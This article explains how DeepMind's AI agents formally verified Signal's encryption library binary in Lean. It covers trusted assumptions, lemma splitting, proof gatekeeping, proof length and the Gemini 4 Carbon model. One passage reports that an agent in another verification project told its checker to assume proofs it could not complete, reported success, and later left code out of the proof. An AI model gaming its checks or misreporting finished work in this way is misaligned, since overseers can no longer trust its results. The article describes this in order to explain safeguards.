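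If the line for `ADD` in the semantics mistakenly omitted "mod 2⁶⁴", Lean would accept a proof that the check on position and length always works. Every step would be valid, but the theorem would not apply to real processors, whose addition wraps around at 2⁶⁴. Running the same instructions on a real chip with many inputs and comparing the results with the semantics can reveal such errors, but only for the inputs tested.

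The description of `ADD` above doesn't include how long the instruction takes. If an operation takes slightly longer for some keys than for others, an attacker who measures the delay may learn something about the key, but a semantics that records only values can't express this. Mazzucato and colleagues use constant running time as an example of a security property in their work on machine code. DeepMind left timing and similar leaks out of scope.

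### The harness binary

The harness binary, which handles one-to-one sessions and messages, combines libsignal 0.105.4 and the spqr library with a small program that Antipov calls libsignal-cli. Its 560 kilobytes of code contain about 140,000 instructions, since every AArch64 instruction is four bytes long. A person who spent one minute on each instruction would need more than a year of full-time work just to read them all once.

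The "unmodified code" that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe is Signal's library, libsignal. DeepMind wrote the small program that calls it, which decides which functions run and in what order. The Signal phone app is a much larger program, and if it called the functions in an order that the theorems don't allow for, the theorems wouldn't apply, even with identical library code. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the researchers expect the results to carry over only to apps that run the protocol code unchanged.

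### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it is claimed to mean, but that the proof doesn't itself establish. Chaudhuri and colleagues discuss it in a section of their paper. It includes the items below, but not the Rust compiler, for the reasons above, or the prover agents, since a correct kernel rejects a false proof even from a dishonest or confused agent.

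The specifications come first, because an error there is the hardest to notice. A specification can be too weak. If the thief in the forward-secrecy theorem could steal keys only after the conversation had ended, the theorem would hold but would give no assurance about a theft in the middle. It can also contain a condition that is never true, which makes the theorem empty:

```lean
theorem always_secure (Secure : Prop) (h : 1 = 2) : Secure := by
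  omega
```

Here `Secure` can be any claim. Lean accepts the theorem because security has to hold only when 1 equals 2, which is never true. The problem is easy to spot in two lines, but several reasonable-looking definitions spread over thousands of lines can also create an impossible condition. Experts make mistakes in this area. Antipov reports that DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, though none in Signal's current code.

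If the AArch64 semantics were wrong about an instruction the harness uses, the theorems would describe a slightly different processor, as in the `ADD` example. A mistake about how the processor loads a value from memory could undermine almost every proof, though a mistake about a rarely used flag might affect none of them.

A bug in Lean's kernel could let through a proof of something false. The kernel is small, and people have written independent checkers for Lean proofs in other programming languages, so a sceptical reader can run a proof through more than one. A false proof would then pass only if all of those checkers shared the bug.

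The cryptographic assumptions differ in that DeepMind could not settle them by being careful. If a mathematician found a fast way to break the elliptic curve that Signal uses, the computational theorems would still be correct, but the ε for that primitive would be large and the bound on the attacker's advantage would be useless. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* describes the assumption as the building blocks being sound, which could mean that the algorithm is hard to break, that the instructions in the binary compute it correctly, or both. If a theorem assumes only that the algorithm is hard to break, its proof must also show that the instructions are correct. A theorem that assumes correct instructions as well would miss an arithmetic error in, for example, the elliptic-curve code, and such an error could reveal keys even though the mathematics of the curve is sound.

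EconoTimes reports that the proof does not cover key generation, so anyone who relies on the theorems has to assume that the phone picks its keys unpredictably. From 2006 to 2008, a mistaken edit to the cryptographic software in Debian, a version of Linux, left only about 32,768 possible keys of each common type and size, few enough for attackers to list them all. A proof that messages are safe as long as nobody knows the keys would still have been valid on those machines, but it would not have protected their owners, because attackers could find the keys.

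The harness also runs on an operating system and a physical chip. It requests outside data from Linux, and the semantics of ARM instructions doesn't describe how Linux responds. If Linux let another program read the harness's memory, or the chip departed from ARM's published behaviour, an attacker could obtain keys even though every theorem was true. Researchers have verified some operating-system software. According to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, the company Proofcraft has proved that seL4, a small operating-system core, prevents the applications running on it from obtaining information without permission. A messaging app needs this kind of isolation, but phones run their apps on far larger systems that have no such proof. Proofcraft's result also depends on assumptions, which the company has published.

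Finally, the theorems must describe the binary that the Rust compiler produced. If someone had copied the wrong file into Lean, or software had split the file into instructions incorrectly, the proof would be about a different program. This is the easiest item to check, because anyone with the same source code, compiler and settings can try to rebuild the harness and compare the two files byte by byte.

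## How the prover agents wrote the proof and how it was accepted

After people approved the specifications, the prover agents had to prove that the harness binary meets them. Antipov reports that five specialists directed the AI agents. According to DeepMind's post, as quoted by Schneier, the agents first wrote the proof and then audited it for places that a person should recheck.

The abstract by Chaudhuri and colleagues and the press coverage don't give the number of agents, their prompts, how they divided the theorems or any special roles they had. The paper has sections on proof synthesis and on the framework in practice. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that Google told WIRED the method needs a lot of computing, but it gives no figure. Antipov notes that DeepMind didn't disclose the cost. By comparison, in *The Prover Is the Judge*, two post-quantum algorithms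 and a prototype of the SSH remote-login protocol together took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in model fees, though for much weaker guarantees.

Lean imposes some structure on a job like this, and developers of similar systems have described how their agents divide the work.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. One of the agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* had a limit of a million tokens, or word fragments. If a line of Lean takes ten tokens, which is a rough guess, the 6.5 million lines of the Signal proof take 65 million. An agent with that limit couldn't read the whole proof at once, so the proof has to consist of smaller theorems that agents can work on separately.

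Suppose a program has a counter below 100, adds one to it and doubles the result. We want to prove that the final number is at most 200:

```lean
theorem part_one (x : Nat) (h : x < 100) : x + 1 ≤ 100 := by
  omega

theorem part_two (y : Nat) (h : y ≤ 100) : 2 * y ≤ 200 := by
  omega

theorem whole (x : Nat) (h : x < 100) : 2 * (x + 1) ≤ 200 :=
  part_two (x + 1) (part_one x h)
```

The first lemma covers the addition and the second covers the doubling. The last line uses the conclusion of `part_one` as the condition that `part_two` requires. Two agents can prove the lemmas at the same time without reading each other's work, because `whole` depends only on what the lemmas state. An agent can also write `whole` first and leave both lemmas as `sorry` for others to fill in.

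In a proof about a binary, many of the lemmas describe functions. A lemma about a key-derivation function might state that if the current key is at one address when the function starts, the next key will be at another address when it returns, and the rest of memory will be unchanged. An agent proves this once from the function's instructions, and every later proof can use the lemma wherever the program calls the function. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat "binary-level guarantees" in one section of their paper and the symbolic and computational proofs in others. This would fit a proof that builds its security theorems on facts about instructions.

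Choosing the lemmas is the difficult part. In the example, somebody had to pick "at most 100" as the fact to carry from the addition to the doubling. "At most 150" is also true and just as easy to prove, but too weak for the second step. "At most 99" is false, because a counter of 99 becomes 100.

### When a proof attempt fails

When an agent fails to prove a lemma, the failure alone doesn't show the cause. *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes several possibilities: the prover may need better guidance, the lemma may be false, or the plan that produced the lemma may be flawed. Many systems respond to every failure by splitting the lemma into smaller ones, which works if the lemma is true but hard. Splitting a false lemma, such as "at most 99", produces at least one smaller lemma that is also false, and the system can use up its budget on a plan that can't work.

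Maestro, which is separate from AlphaProof Code, requires provers to report why they failed. A coordinator that sees the whole proof then decides whether to advise the prover, correct the lemma or discard part of the plan. With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of the 48 theorems in the June 2026 release of the arXivLean benchmark, while Anthropic's own coding agent proved 19 with the same model. Adamczewski had found no benefit from a more complicated agent design on a set of integer-sequence conjectures, so the value of coordination seems to depend on the problems and the kind of coordination.

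A proof about software can also fail because the program is wrong. The agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* classified each unproved check as, for example, a real bug, a missing condition or a limitation of the tool. They could rewrite the code to fix a bug, and Maestro also sends code back for repair after a counterexample. DeepMind's agents couldn't change libsignal's code, because the goal was to prove something about the code as Signal wrote it. A real flaw would have blocked the theorem until Signal's engineers fixed the code or people decided that the specification demanded too much.

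A large team also needs a way to share finished lemmas, or several agents may prove the same fact about the same function. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools and a shared database. DeepMind's earlier AlphaProof Nexus kept a shared pool of partial proofs. Chaudhuri and colleagues don't mention a database or a pool in their abstract.

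### Gatekeeping

Gatekeeping is the stage at which the framework accepts or rejects a submitted proof. According to the abstract, a proof counts only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so a prover agent's own report that it has finished is not enough. Such reports are sometimes wrong, as the invented lemmas in the AlphaProof Nexus experiments showed.

The words "against the approved specification" are as important as the kernel, because the kernel will check any theorem it receives:

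```lean
def Secure : Prop := True

theorem signal_secure : Secure := trivial
```

The kernel accepts this theorem, but the first line defines `Secure` as a statement that is always true. Despite its name, the theorem therefore proves nothing about Signal. To be useful, an acceptance procedure has to prevent changes to the approved statement and to every definition it depends on.

Checking a proof also means checking what it assumes. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, and a Lean command lists the axioms behind any theorem. The list also includes any `sorry` left in the lemmas the theorem depends on. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, makes this inspection one of four checks for AI-written proofs. The others look for forbidden proof commands, try to refute the statement being proved, and score how well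 the formal statement matches the original problem. Yang and colleagues designed the checks because the success rates that developers report for AI provers can include flawed proofs and proofs of statements that are empty or don't match the problem.

A recent release of AI-written mathematics shows why the approved statement matters. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, examines 722 papers that OpenAI published in October 2026. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main result, but a reader who knew only that the paper came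 with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked it.

Trying to prove a specification can also expose some mistakes in it. The same post gives a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but the kernel will never accept a complete proof of it. If DeepMind's specifications had required something false of libsignal, the prover agents would likewise have been unable to finish. A specification that requires too little is unlikely to be exposed this way, because a weaker theorem is usually easier to prove.

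### The same principle with a weaker gate

*The Prover Is the Judge* divides the work in the same way but uses a different tool. The agent writes the code and its conditions. GNATprove, the verification tool for the SPARK language, turns these into proof obligations and uses automatic solvers to determine whether they hold. It proved 49,280 obligations in total.

Even so, when an agent working on the post-quantum algorithm ML-KEM couldn't prove some obligations, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed. The supervisor added a rule against doing this, but the agent later left pieces of code out of the proof. An automatic ban on leaving code out wasn't practical, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, is legitimately outside the proof. The supervisor therefore relied on written instructions and human review.

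AlphaProof Code's gate should be harder to get around for two reasons. The prover agents don't write the specification, whereas the SPARK agent wrote both the program and the conditions it had to meet. Anyone can also find a step left as `sorry` by listing the axioms the theorem depends on. But even a perfect gate leaves one of the SPARK project's problems unsolved.

The agent there wrote code for SSH, which derives each session key by hashing several values in a fixed order. It swapped two of them:

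required: key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session ID)

written: key = HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session ID)

All the obligations passed because none concerned the order. The handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, also succeeded, and the error appeared only when the first encrypted packet failed to decrypt. A security proof might miss the same mistake, because two copies of a program with the swapped order could still communicate, and the swap might not help an attacker find the key. The specification has to state the order, or someone has to test the program against another implementation, to rule the mistake out.

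The acceptance check also depends on the kernel. The Xena post links to an August 2026 post-mortem by de Moura on a soundness bug in the kernel, a type of bug that can let it accept a false proof. The Signal proof came three months later, and anyone can rerun it with a newer kernel or an independent checker.

That may require a large computer. When Anthropic asked the blogger to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's own machine ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. The Signal proof is half as long, though it doesn't necessarily need half the memory. Newzroom dot Africa says anyone can replay the proof on their own computer, but an ordinary laptop may not have enough memory.

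### Three counts of the same proof

DeepMind has given three figures for the size of the proof. Its web page's description, which search engines and social networks can display as a summary, gives "over three million lines". The post by Kohli and Chaudhuri on that page gives "over six million", and the paper gives about 6.5 million.

The second and third figures agree. The first is also true, since 6.5 million is more than three million, but it would be an odd way to describe a proof twice that size. EconoTimes, VPNLab and Antipov use the paper's figure and don't explain the lower one. DeepMind may have written the description while the agents were still working, or the two counts may treat comments, blank lines or parts of the proof differently. The paper's figure is the best one to use because it is the most precise and anyone can count the lines in the public Lean code.

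That figure works out to about 250 lines of proof for each of the 26,000 trusted lines, and about 46 for each of the 140,000 instructions in the harness. The agents averaged about 230,000 lines a day over the four weeks, or two to three a second. They probably wrote faster than that while proving, because the four weeks presumably included work on the specifications and the count excludes failed attempts.

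### Why proofs about machine code are long

A single line of source code often becomes several machine instructions, and the proof has to account for each of them. These two copy eight bytes from one place in memory to another:

```
LDR X3, [X1]
STR X3, [X2]
```

The first instruction loads the eight bytes at the address in register X1 into register X3. The second stores them at the address in X2. To use this copy in a larger proof, an agent has to prove that both addresses are valid, that the right bytes arrive and that every other byte of memory keeps its value. The last fact is easy to overlook, but a later lemma about a secret key stored elsewhere in memory would depend on it.

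Writing to one region of memory can change the data in another only if the two overlap. In Rust, the compiler enforces a rule that while one part of a program can change a piece of data, no other part can use it (programmers can opt out in specially marked code). The compiled binary keeps only addresses, so the proof has to show again that the regions are separate. Ten regions form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Good lemmas about memory layout can cover many pairs at once, but somebody has to find and prove them.

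Branches make the proof harder, because a program that makes 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row can take 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. To avoid proving a theorem about each route, the prover looks for a fact that is true wherever two routes meet again, and continues from there. A loop needs a similar fact, called an invariant, that is true before the first round and stays true after every round. In a loop that adds up a list, the invariant could be that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. The binary doesn't contain these facts either, so the prover has to find them.

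According to Lean's slides, tools that generate proof obligations automatically have scaled badly in both Lean and Rocq, another proof assistant, where Adam Chlipala's research group documented the problem. Andres Erbsen, a verification specialist at Google, has reduced the problem to a minimal challenge.

After all this work on instructions, the agents still had to prove that the behaviour of the binary implies the four security properties.

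Some of the length may come from how agents write. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, the agent repeated the logic of the FrodoKEM algorithm for each key size when it could have written the code once in a general form. People tend to shorten proofs because they have to maintain them and colleagues have to read them. An agent has less reason to shorten a proof that the kernel accepts.

### What the length measures

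The same theorem can have a short proof and a long one:

```lean
theorem sum_short (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = c + b + a := by
  omega

theorem sum_long (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = c + b + a := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm a b]
  rw [Nat.add_comm (b + a) c]
  rw [Nat.add_assoc c b a]
```

The first proof relies on `omega`, while the second reorders the numbers one step at a time. Both prove the same fact, and the kernel checks both completely, so the second proof's length doesn't make it more convincing or show that the problem is harder. If DeepMind's agents rewrote the Signal proof in a million lines, the theorems would give Signal's users the same assurance as before.

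Counts from different tools are even harder to compare. GNATprove's solvers found most of the proofs for those 49,280 obligations by themselves, so the programmer's files contain almost no proof text. The project has about 77,700 lines of code, including the conditions that the agents wrote to guide the solvers, which is a tiny fraction of the line count for the Signal work. The project is smaller, and most of its theorems only rule out run-time errors such as overflow, but the ratio of the line counts is a poor measure of how much smaller it is.

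Other Lean projects give some sense of the proof's scale. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a "massive group project", written almost entirely by people, that came to 35,600 lines. On average, DeepMind's agents produced that many lines in under four hours. A more recent project is Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean mathematics. According to Xena, in November 2026 the file containing the statement of the classification of finite simple groups imported more than 250,000 lines of the library, in more than 900 files. The Signal proof is about 26 times as long as that part of Tau Ceti.

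Two other AI-written proofs are longer than the Signal proof. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The formal proof has about 100,000 lines of Lean for each page of the original, partly because it must include background that mathematicians usually cite. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean*, the Riemann hypothesis proof has 17 million lines.

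| Lean code | Lines | Main author |
|---|---|---|
| Group project described by theHigherGeometer | 35,600 | People |
| Part of Tau Ceti behind one theorem statement | More than 250,000 | AI |
| Signal proof | About 6.5 million | Gemini agents |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | Claude agents |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | AI, with Claude |

The table mixes two kinds of writing. A library is meant for reuse, so its contributors try to state each result in a general form that others can build on. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor distinguish this from verifying a single result, where the author mainly wants to know that the result is correct. The Signal proof is closer to verifying a single result, since its theorems concern one binary. Its description of AArch64 and general lemmas about memory and arithmetic could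 be useful for verifying other programs, but most facts about particular instructions in the harness would not be, however many lines they take up.

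## Gemini 4 Carbon, the model that ran the prover agents

Kohli and Chaudhuri call the model behind the prover agents "Gemini Carbon". Google has only one model called Carbon, Gemini 4 Carbon, and put it on general sale the day their post appeared, so there is little doubt about which model they mean. The exact version is less clear, because Chaudhuri and colleagues don't name a model in their abstract or mention a version number, settings or extra training in Lean.

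These details could affect the result, because a model can perform quite differently depending on how long it reasons before answering. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google also offers a cybersecurity version of Carbon with fewer guardrails, the filters and training that make a model refuse dangerous requests. An agent that proves Signal secure has to reason at length about how an attacker might steal keys, and an overly strict guardrail could interrupt it. Nobody has reported which version DeepMind's agents used.

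Ganglani writes, without giving a source, that AlphaProof Code has the "same proof-search machinery" as AlphaProof, which would imply a component trained specifically on Lean. Chaudhuri and colleagues list no such component in their abstract. Carbon may not have needed one, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older general model, already wrote the Lean code in AlphaProof Nexus.

### Release and the four weeks of work

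Kavukcuoglu (2026), Google's chief AI architect, announced the model on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. At first only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it, through Google's Fairwind Program. Google said it wanted to gather feedback and improve the guardrails before a wider release, according to Franzen (2026) in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. Google had also released its previous flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to Fairwind partners first, on 30 September, and to everyone else on 13 October.

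DeepMind released Carbon more widely on 10 November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers four hours after DeepMind's post about Signal, which is timestamped 12:00 UTC. Developers pay $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and both prices will later double. Consumers need a Google AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $99.99 a month in the United States.

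The WIRED passage that Schneier quotes gives the length of the Signal project as four weeks but no start or end date. If the four weeks were consecutive and ended by 10 November, the work began at least 15 days before Google announced Carbon, on or before 13 October, and more than half of the project took place before the announcement.

The agents probably used Carbon before its release, since Google's staff were already using it before the announcement and DeepMind is part of Google. But the team might have spent the early weeks on specifications, with other models, and run the prover agents only in the last 13 days. Companies often keep adjusting a model until its release, so someone who repeats the work with the public version might get somewhat better or worse results than DeepMind did.

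### What Carbon can do

Carbon's most relevant ability is working on one task for a long time. "Internally, our teams have seen Carbon run for days," Kavukcuoglu wrote in the announcement, as quoted by Franzen. Google says the model keeps working after failed approaches while it diagnoses and fixes bugs in large codebases. A prover agent needs the same persistence because many of its attempts fail. However, this is Google's description of its own product, and it doesn't include a success rate or the number of failed runs.

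Even a persistent model can produce only a limited amount of text at once. Argon can handle just over a million tokens of input and output together, and by default it writes at most 65,536 tokens per response. Google didn't publish Carbon's limits when it announced the model. If they are the same as Argon's, the finished Signal proof, at roughly 65 million tokens, would fill about a thousand default maximum-length responses. In that case, some of the persistence must come from the surrounding software, which has to save finished work and give each new session the parts it needs.

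The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 59 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests to measure general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Argon 50. Carbon led for less than two weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and it took first place. In Google's own comparison, Carbon had the best result in 15 of 17 rows, but an OpenAI model did better on one of the software engineering tests.

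TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a page in a software directory, lists cybersecurity figures from Google's announcement. Carbon scored 88.2 percent on SEC-bench Pro, 71.0 percent on CWE-bench and 54.8 percent on ExploitGym. Google also reported that Carbon succeeded twice as often as Argon on an internal test of writing secure code. Google ran the three named benchmarks without guardrails, so ordinary customers may see lower scores. The skills these tests measure overlap only partly with those needed for proving. An agent can find a vulnerability by examining only one suspicious function, but a proof has to account for every instruction that could affect the result.

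The evidence on mathematics comes from a different agent system, DeepMind's internal Cogentic. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December, DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano posted preprints that present a proof of the Cohen–Lenstra 5-torsion conjecture, a 1984 prediction in number theory. The conjecture is that a quantity that measures part of the structure of a family of number systems averages exactly 2. Gemini 4 agents in Cogentic generated the arguments. By 5 December DeepMind had not published the Lean code for the proof, so nobody outside the company could check it yet. Gemini 4 includes both Argon and Carbon, so this is evidence about the model family more than about Carbon itself.

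Carbon trails several rivals on professional tasks, and it had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge. A model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact, often when it should have said it didn't know. Google released no technical report with the announcement and didn't disclose the model's size. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, which lists documents on how the company designed and evaluated its models, included a card for Argon but none for Carbon.

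### Why errors matter more in a specification than in a proof

A higher hallucination rate looks like a poor qualification for work on security, but it does little harm in a proof. Suppose an agent needs a lemma about halving a number and doubling the result:

```lean
theorem halve_double (n : Nat) : n / 2 * 2 = n := by
  omega
```

This is true in ordinary algebra, but in Lean, division of natural numbers drops the remainder, so 7 / 2 is 3, and doubling 3 gives 6. `omega` fails, Lean reports an error, and the agent can add the condition that n is even. The mistake takes a little time to fix, but it can't get into the finished proof.

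The same is true of a model that fails often. If an agent proves a certain lemma in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

Lean identifies the attempt that worked, so nobody has to read the other 19. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model may repeat the same mistake. When that happens, the agent needs more attempts or a different approach.

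Other researchers have had similar experiences with cryptographic code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes agents that generated about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof, with Claude Opus 4.6 completing most of the proofs. The researchers found that Lean gives models clear goals and "detects most hallucinations and errors". Most theorems also had short proofs, with only 14 longer than 500 lines, so a failed attempt seldom wasted much work.

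A mistake in a specification often produces no such error message. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes an example from a project that used Claude and GPT agents to formalise methods for sharing secret keys. In one AI-written protocol, the final key was a hash of Alice's and Bob's key strings combined. Neither of them had both strings, so neither could have computed the key. The definition was still mathematically valid, since a function in Lean can take any two strings as input. People found the mistake when they reviewed the definition.

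The arithmetic is also much less favourable. Imagine a specification with 500 definitions, each of which a model gets right 99 percent of the time. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or less than one percent. If human reviewers catch 19 of every 20 mistakes, the chance rises to 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 78 percent, which still leaves more than one chance in five that something is wrong. These numbers are invented, and some mistakes would be harmless. But a model can't fix this by trying again, because nothing tells it which definition is wrong.

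*Pre-QED* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in verification by AI agents has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. One of its examples is a system that avoids writing specifications by reusing fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers already use to test their code with random inputs. The system turns each harness into a theorem that the compiled program never crashes, and an agent proves it. This saves work, but developers wrote the harnesses for testing, so the theorems may leave out much of what the developers care about.

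Carbon's hallucinations would therefore have been more dangerous if it had helped to write the specifications.

### The mix of models that helped with the specifications

It is unknown whether Carbon helped translate Signal's security goals into specifications. According to Ganglani's account of DeepMind's announcement, researchers used a "mix of models" for this task. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention a human-guided specification agent in their abstract but don't identify the models behind it. The mix could have included Carbon, Argon, older Gemini models or another company's models.

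Ganglani thinks DeepMind chose different models because the two jobs need different abilities, and compares this with using one Claude model for tool-heavy work and another for prose on the blog. That is plausible, but DeepMind may instead have wanted one model to review another's draft, since different models tend to make different mistakes, or Carbon may not have been ready when work on the specifications began.

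In the quantum cryptography project, Claude set proving tasks for GLM-5.3-Flash, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, and then Claude and GPT reviewed the results. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than a kernel check, because models are trained on much of the same text and can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

### How much was due to Carbon and how much to the framework

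In their abstract, Chaudhuri and colleagues report one complete proof from one framework. They don't compare this result there with another model's in the same framework, or with Carbon's in a simpler one. We therefore can't tell from the Signal result how much of the success was due to the model.

Earlier results are mixed on whether the model or the design of the agents matters more. The basic AlphaProof Nexus agent failed when it ran on smaller models, which suggests that the model mattered most. But Maestro did much better than Anthropic's own coding agent when both used the same Claude model, so the design of the agents clearly mattered there.

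*ProofCoder* (2026) allows both kinds of comparison on software. It reports how many of 200 lemmas about programs each system proved in the proof assistant Rocq. The researchers tested ProofCoder and an earlier system, AutoRocq, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and they also list AutoRocq's original score with GPT-4.1. Three of their results separate the effect of the model from that of the framework:

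| Framework | Model | All lemmas (200) | Assertions (49) | Overflow (30) | Loop invariants (121) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRocq | GPT-4.1 | 70 | 21 | 11 | 38 |
| AutoRocq | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86 | 30 | 22 | 34 |
| ProofCoder, tactic-level version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 111 | 31 | 22 | 58 |

The newer model raised the share of lemmas proved from 35 to 43 percent, and the new framework raised it further, to 55.5 percent. The newer model doubled the number of overflow lemmas proved but did slightly worse on loop invariants, which accounted for almost all of the new framework's gain. A proof about a binary needs both overflow lemmas and loop invariants, so the Signal work could have depended heavily on both the model and the framework.

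Even these figures don't divide the credit exactly. The table has no result for GPT-4.1 in ProofCoder, and an older model might have benefited either less or more from the better framework. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are from 2025 and much weaker than Carbon, so the proportions may not apply to Carbon.

A proper test for Signal would need at least four combinations, with Carbon and Argon each run in both AlphaProof Code and a simple loop with Lean's error messages. Every run would have to use the same binary, approved specifications, AArch64 semantics, Lean version, budget and amount of human help. Unequal budgets could make a weaker model look stronger than it is, for example if it had ten times as many attempts. Since few combinations might finish the whole proof, the researchers would also need a finer measure than success or failure, such as the number of lemmas proved within the budget,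 averaged over several runs.

The finished proof has been public since 10 November, which further complicates such a test. An agent with internet access could copy it, and future models may be trained on it. Outsiders could run part of the experiment now by taking DeepMind's Lean code, deleting the proofs and giving the theorems to their own agents offline. They would have to decide whether to delete the statements of the intermediate lemmas too. Leaving them in would give the agents a plan that DeepMind's agents had to find themselves, and so make the other systems look better than they are. To test Carbon inside AlphaProof Code, outsiders would also need the software that ran DeepMind's agents.

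## What people did and what agents did

The headline of Ferreira's Tom's Hardware article (25 November 2026) describes the project as "human-bot cooperation for speedy work". People and agents cooperated more closely at some stages than at others. In the paper's abstract, Chaudhuri and colleagues call the specification agent "human-guided" and the prover agents "autonomous".

### From security goals to an audited proof

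Schock (2026), in the German news article *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung*, reports that human experts chose which properties the agents should prove. They also had to decide what to leave out, such as group messaging, which DeepMind postponed.

Turning a goal into a specification takes many smaller decisions. Forward secrecy, for example, has to allow for messages that arrive out of order. If Bob's phone receives the fifth message before the fourth, it computes the fourth key and stores it until the fourth message arrives. A thief who takes the phone in the meantime gets that key, so the specification needs an exception for messages still on their way. If the exception is too narrow, the theorem is false and the prover agents will never finish. An exception that is too wide lets them finish, but with a theorem that leaves out messages Signal does protect.

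Researchers drafted the specifications with what DeepMind's post calls "a mix of models". Antipov names Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If this is right, Carbon worked on both the specifications and the proofs, and its tendency to hallucinate could have caused mistakes in the specifications that Lean can't catch. If Carbon misread something while drafting a specification, a prover agent running on Carbon might misread it the same way and notice nothing odd about the theorem. Claude may have caught some of these mistakes. The main safeguard was that human experts reviewed every specification, according to the post, which Schneier quotes.

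Human review of the statements is useful only if the agents then prove those same statements. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out that a successful check in Lean doesn't by itself show that an agent kept the intended statement, or that it submitted the same file that people later reviewed. AlphaProof Code's gatekeeping stage addresses this by accepting proofs only against the approved specification.

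The prover agents worked too fast for anyone to follow line by line. Antipov writes that five specialists directed them, which probably means that people assigned work and stepped in when something went wrong, though the press accounts don't describe how often that happened. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) gives some idea of the routine in a similar project, where many copies of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, work in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Each agent edits its own copy of the project, runs the proof checker, and merges its changes with those of the other agents. The agents also keep shared notes, which include failed approaches to avoid. They are allowed to change most of the specifications as they go, whereas DeepMind's prover agents had to meet specifications that people had already approved.

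Once the proof was finished, agents audited it and marked areas that needed a second look, and human experts read those areas.

Schock reports that Signal's staff contributed too, by giving feedback on the method, and that Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, praised the approach. Schock's article, which carries a notice that AI helped to produce it, doesn't describe the feedback. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* quotes Kret as saying that the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the code's privacy guarantees. Neither article reports that Signal's engineers approved the specifications, and staff could have given feedback on the method without checking the thousands of lines of definitions. The engineers' approval would be valuable because they know best which exceptions the protocol is meant to have, such as the one for late messages.

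### The one percent marked for people

According to DeepMind's post, the areas that the agents marked made up "just one percent of the codebase". "Codebase" could mean Signal's code or the Lean code. One percent of the 140,000 machine instructions in the harness would be 1,400 instructions, but the Lean code makes more sense because the post adds that Lean automatically checks the rest. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* takes it to mean the Lean code and describes the marked part as roughly one percent of the 6.5 million lines.

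That would be about 65,000 lines, two and a half times as many as the 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and AArch64 semantics. The trusted lines are a smaller share of the total:

26,000 / 6,500,000 = 0.4%

The agents may have marked other material as well, such as lemmas that connect the machine code to the security definitions. DeepMind may also have rounded up. The web page's description, with its figure of "over three million lines", suggests another possibility:

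26,000 / 3,000,000 ≈ 0.87%

This rounds to one percent. If someone calculated the percentage when the proof was about half its final length, the marked part and the trusted part could be the same 26,000 lines. No source confirms this, but it would explain both the percentage and the lower line count.

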